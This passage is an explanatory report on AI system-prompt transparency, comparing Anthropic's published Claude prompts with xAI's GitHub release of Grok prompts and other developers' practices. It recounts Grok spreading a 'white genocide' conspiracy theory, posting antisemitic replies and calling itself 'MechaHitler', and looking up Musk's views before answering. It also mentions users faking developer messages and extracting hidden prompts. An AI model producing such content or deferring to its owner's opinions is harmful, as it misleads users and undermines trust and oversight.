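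Security is a stronger reason for withholding reminders than for withholding the rest. The Fable prompts warn Claude that users can add text to their own messages and pretend it came from Anthropic. Someone who knew the wording of a real reminder could write a more convincing fake. Knowing the triggers could also help people word requests to avoid them. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its child safety rules, which tell Claude not to explain exactly where it draws the line because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it". But that rule covers Claude's answers, and Anthropic published the rule itself.

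The security argument is less convincing for search rules and tool descriptions. Shaked Reiner argued in 2024 that attackers will get the core prompts anyway. The same applies to these instructions, since extracted copies circulate soon after a new model appears. Ordinary users have to rely on those copies, which may be inaccurate.

The strongest argument for publishing more comes from Anthropic's account of how it uses the prompt. In its safety evaluation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with these problems. Outsiders can read at least one version of the fix, because the published Fable 5 prompt has long sections on both subjects, but they can't check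 whether chats with web search on have the same rules or whether Anthropic has since changed them there.

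## What xAI and others did afterwards

Among Anthropic's major competitors, only xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, seems to have published its chatbot's system prompts. The chatbot, Grok, has its own website and apps and also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X, when users tag it. xAI began publishing the prompts in May 2025, almost nine months after Anthropic, in response to an embarrassing incident.

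### The May 2025 incident and xAI's promise

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that in several replies, Grok claimed its instructions required it to treat the genocide as real.

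The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that xAI ignored journalists' questions for more than a day before posting a statement. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person.

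xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change. It also promised internal checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, since whoever made this edit had got around the existing process, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The publishing promise was more ambitious than Anthropic's, because Alex Albert had offered a log of changes but had not invited comments on them.

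This was xAI's second such incident in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had blamed an employee's unapproved edit. In a post he later deleted, apparently about that edit, Babuschkin wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", explaining that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. Until May, however, users had to extract the text from Grok themselves.

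The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* highlighted some of the newly published lines. One instruction for the bot on X was "You are extremely skeptical", and another was not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The day after the "white genocide" replies, Grok had attributed the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust to "mainstream" sources and cast doubt on it. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives might have caused this. The published prompt makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

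The Decoder also pointed out that xAI could change Grok's behavior without changing the prompt. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt was the same. Further training could have that effect, and published prompts would not show it. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such methods too.

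### The promise under strain in July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the weekend of 4 July not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The new line was public, so outsiders could identify it as a possible cause. Willison thought it was probably part of the problem, along with an instruction to assume that the media are biased. xAI may have agreed, because it deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and what users think of them, reproduces the deletion among other edits.

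On 12 July, xAI gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. These affected how the bot interpreted users' posts and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI quoted some of them, including one telling Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

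Willison searched the published history and found that this line had never been there (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). The instructions that xAI said caused the damage were therefore missing from the GitHub record it had set up two months earlier so that people could check its instructions, and anyone relying on that record would have blamed the wrong text.

xAI may not have hidden the old instructions deliberately. If employees copied prompts to GitHub by hand, text that a software fault added to the live prompt would not have appeared there. Willison called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged xAI to make the repository, as GitHub calls a collection of files, update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. In the Hacker News discussion *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, the researcher Jeremy Howard also said that the repository was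 out of step with the running product.

xAI's explanation may itself be incomplete. Willison quoted the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it credulous to blame a prompt alone, since a small edit to the prompt could not push other companies' models into praising Nazis. Willison replied that even if the prompt did set off the behavior, the fact that it could do so reflected badly on xAI's approach to safety.

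Howard and Willison discussed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a version sold for $300 a month, refused to reveal its prompt. Howard believed xAI was blocking it on purpose, which would have contradicted Babuschkin's earlier statement. Willison later added that the cause might be a display fault, and the matter remained unsettled.

### The Musk searches

xAI handled another problem that month much more openly. After Grok 4 came out on 9 July, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. When one user asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched X for what Musk had written about the conflict.

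The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that nothing in the published prompt told Grok to do this. The prompt instead called for sources representing all sides. Willison thought the model had learned who built it and who owned the company, and had inferred that Musk's opinions were relevant. His explanation assumes no unpublished instruction was involved, and the apology of 12 July gave people less reason to assume that.

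By 13 July, xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model. On 15 July, it published further edits. One required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok has no surname, so when asked "What is your surname?" it had searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and given that as its answer. Willison (2025) linked to both edits the same day and noted that xAI soon added the words "even when asked" to the second.

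This is the best example of xAI keeping its promise. The company admitted the fault, explained the cause and published the exact wording of the fix, which outsiders could read immediately.

### The repository in 2026

xAI did not keep this up. A September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub page, which now carries the name SpaceXAI, gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts. xAI had updated three of its other repositories on 10 September 2026, so it had not abandoned GitHub. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, rated the repository inactive in May.

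The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says xAI last updated its published prompts in December 2025, but GitHub's date is more reliable. The index lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, and the button that explains a post. It also lists text that xAI adds to API requests, and Anthropic's pledge does not cover text of that kind.

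The index does not list a prompt for Grok 4.1. xAI released that model on 17 November 2025, according to its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), so the update a day later may have been connected with the release. By August 2026, xAI was promoting Grok 4.6 and had not updated the repository for nine months. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts unchanged all that time, since it had edited one of them on at least three days in a single week of July 2025.

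xAI had invited feedback on every change, and people kept commenting after it stopped publishing changes. The repository had 46 open issues (comments or complaints that nobody had closed) in a copy of the page from autumn 2025, and 66 in September 2026.

### How the two practices compare

xAI's format is better suited to tracking edits. Readers of Anthropic's log have to find the differences themselves or use a tool such as Willison's, while GitHub marks them in every commit. Altering an old version without notice is also harder, because anyone with an earlier copy of the history would find that the two no longer match. Anthropic has altered at least two old log entries. xAI also explained some of its edits, whereas Anthropic's log gives no reasons.

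However, a commit shows only when xAI changed the file. Nothing on GitHub confirms that Grok used that text, and Anthropic's log doesn't confirm that Claude used the published prompts. In the July incident, live instructions were missing from the public record, as confirmed by xAI's own quotation of them. Nobody has documented a similar case for Claude's core prompt, though Anthropic openly leaves out whole categories of text, such as tool descriptions.

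Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts for much longer than xAI, whose last known update came six months after its promise. The Future of Life Institute's list, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, shows a total of 25 published versions for 13 Claude models, and Anthropic has continued to publish since. One possible reason for the difference is that xAI published its prompts to repair its reputation and had less to gain once the scandal had passed. Anthropic was also responding to complaints, but they were milder, and it had already explained a prompt in public before they arose.

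xAI published under pressure again in July 2026. Users had discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload entire folders of their files to xAI's cloud storage, in one case including passwords and private documents. xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code, presumably to regain trust, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. The code includes the tool's system prompts. One of them, for the helper agents that the tool starts, forbids revealing its contents to the user. The release arrived as a single commit, so it had no history of earlier edits.

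### What other developers publish

In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. This was not literally true, because xAI's repository was still online and included the prompt for Grok's website. But xAI had not updated the repository for five months, so the description is fair if it means labs that keep their published prompts up to date.

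OpenAI publishes the prompts for Codex, its coding tool, but not those for ChatGPT. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5, which Willison quoted in April 2026, tell the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI has also published the text that Codex automatically adds at the end of a turn when working towards a goal set by the user. Anthropic keeps the wording of its comparable reminders private.

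The rest of OpenAI's practice is less open. In July 2025, it said it had built ChatGPT's study mode from instructions written with teachers and other experts, but Willison had to ask ChatGPT for the text. He got the same answer each time, and OpenAI mostly did not seem to be trying to keep such prompts secret. A month later, Willison found that GPT-5 had hidden instructions even when developers supplied their own through the API. The model gave the current date although Willison had not provided it. Someone else extracted what seemed to be the rest of the instructions, including a setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison wanted official documentation, arguing that developers should know everything the model receives.

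The French company Mistral also released the prompts and code of its coding tool, Vibe. The table combines these releases with the index's findings on chat products. "Not established" means evidence is missing.

| Developer | Chat prompts | Coding tool prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompt published | Not published |
| xAI | Published, last known update November 2025 | Published July 2026 |
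| OpenAI | **Not published** | Published |
| Mistral | **Not published** | Published |
| Google DeepMind | **Not published** | Not established |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | **Not published** | Not established |

The index rates OpenAI and Mistral as having "no transparency" on system prompts for their deployed models. This rating overlooks their coding tools, where both companies are more open with programmers than Anthropic is.

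Some developers let anyone download their models. Whoever runs a downloaded model chooses its system prompt, so there is no single prompt to publish. But Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) also ran their own chatbots and did not disclose those prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

### System prompts in government rules

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025 edition), requires signatories to describe in a "Model Report" how they intend a model to behave. The description must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, the topics it should refuse, and "the system prompt". The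 measure does not require companies to publish the prompt.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter that contains this measure, but Meta declined to sign. So several companies that don't publish their chat prompts have agreed to include a system prompt in a formal report. The measure refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, but Anthropic uses several versions for the same model.

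Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes. Such rules may help officials or government buyers without letting ordinary users read the prompts. The 109 people surveyed in the same study overwhelmingly favored transparency about system prompts.

### Whether anyone followed Anthropic

There is no good evidence that xAI was following Anthropic's example. xAI presented publication as a remedy for the unauthorized edit, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* described it as part of the company's "mea culpa". In a now-deleted post, Babuschkin gave another motive, that he believed users should see Grok's instructions, but he did not mention Anthropic either.

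Neowin (2025) wrongly reported that xAI was the first frontier AI company to make its system prompts public. The Verge was more accurate, reporting that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies it had checked that had published theirs. People at xAI may well have known about Anthropic's log, and the precedent may have made publishing seem less risky. But the timing alone isn't enough to show this, and xAI had its own obvious reason to publish.

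Reporters in 2024 saw Anthropic's log as an attempt to pressure competitors into doing the same. If so, it has had little visible effect on chat products. The institute's comparisons from July 2025, November 2025 and July 2026 all list the same two publishers, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have since published prompts for coding tools, but as part of releasing the tools' code.
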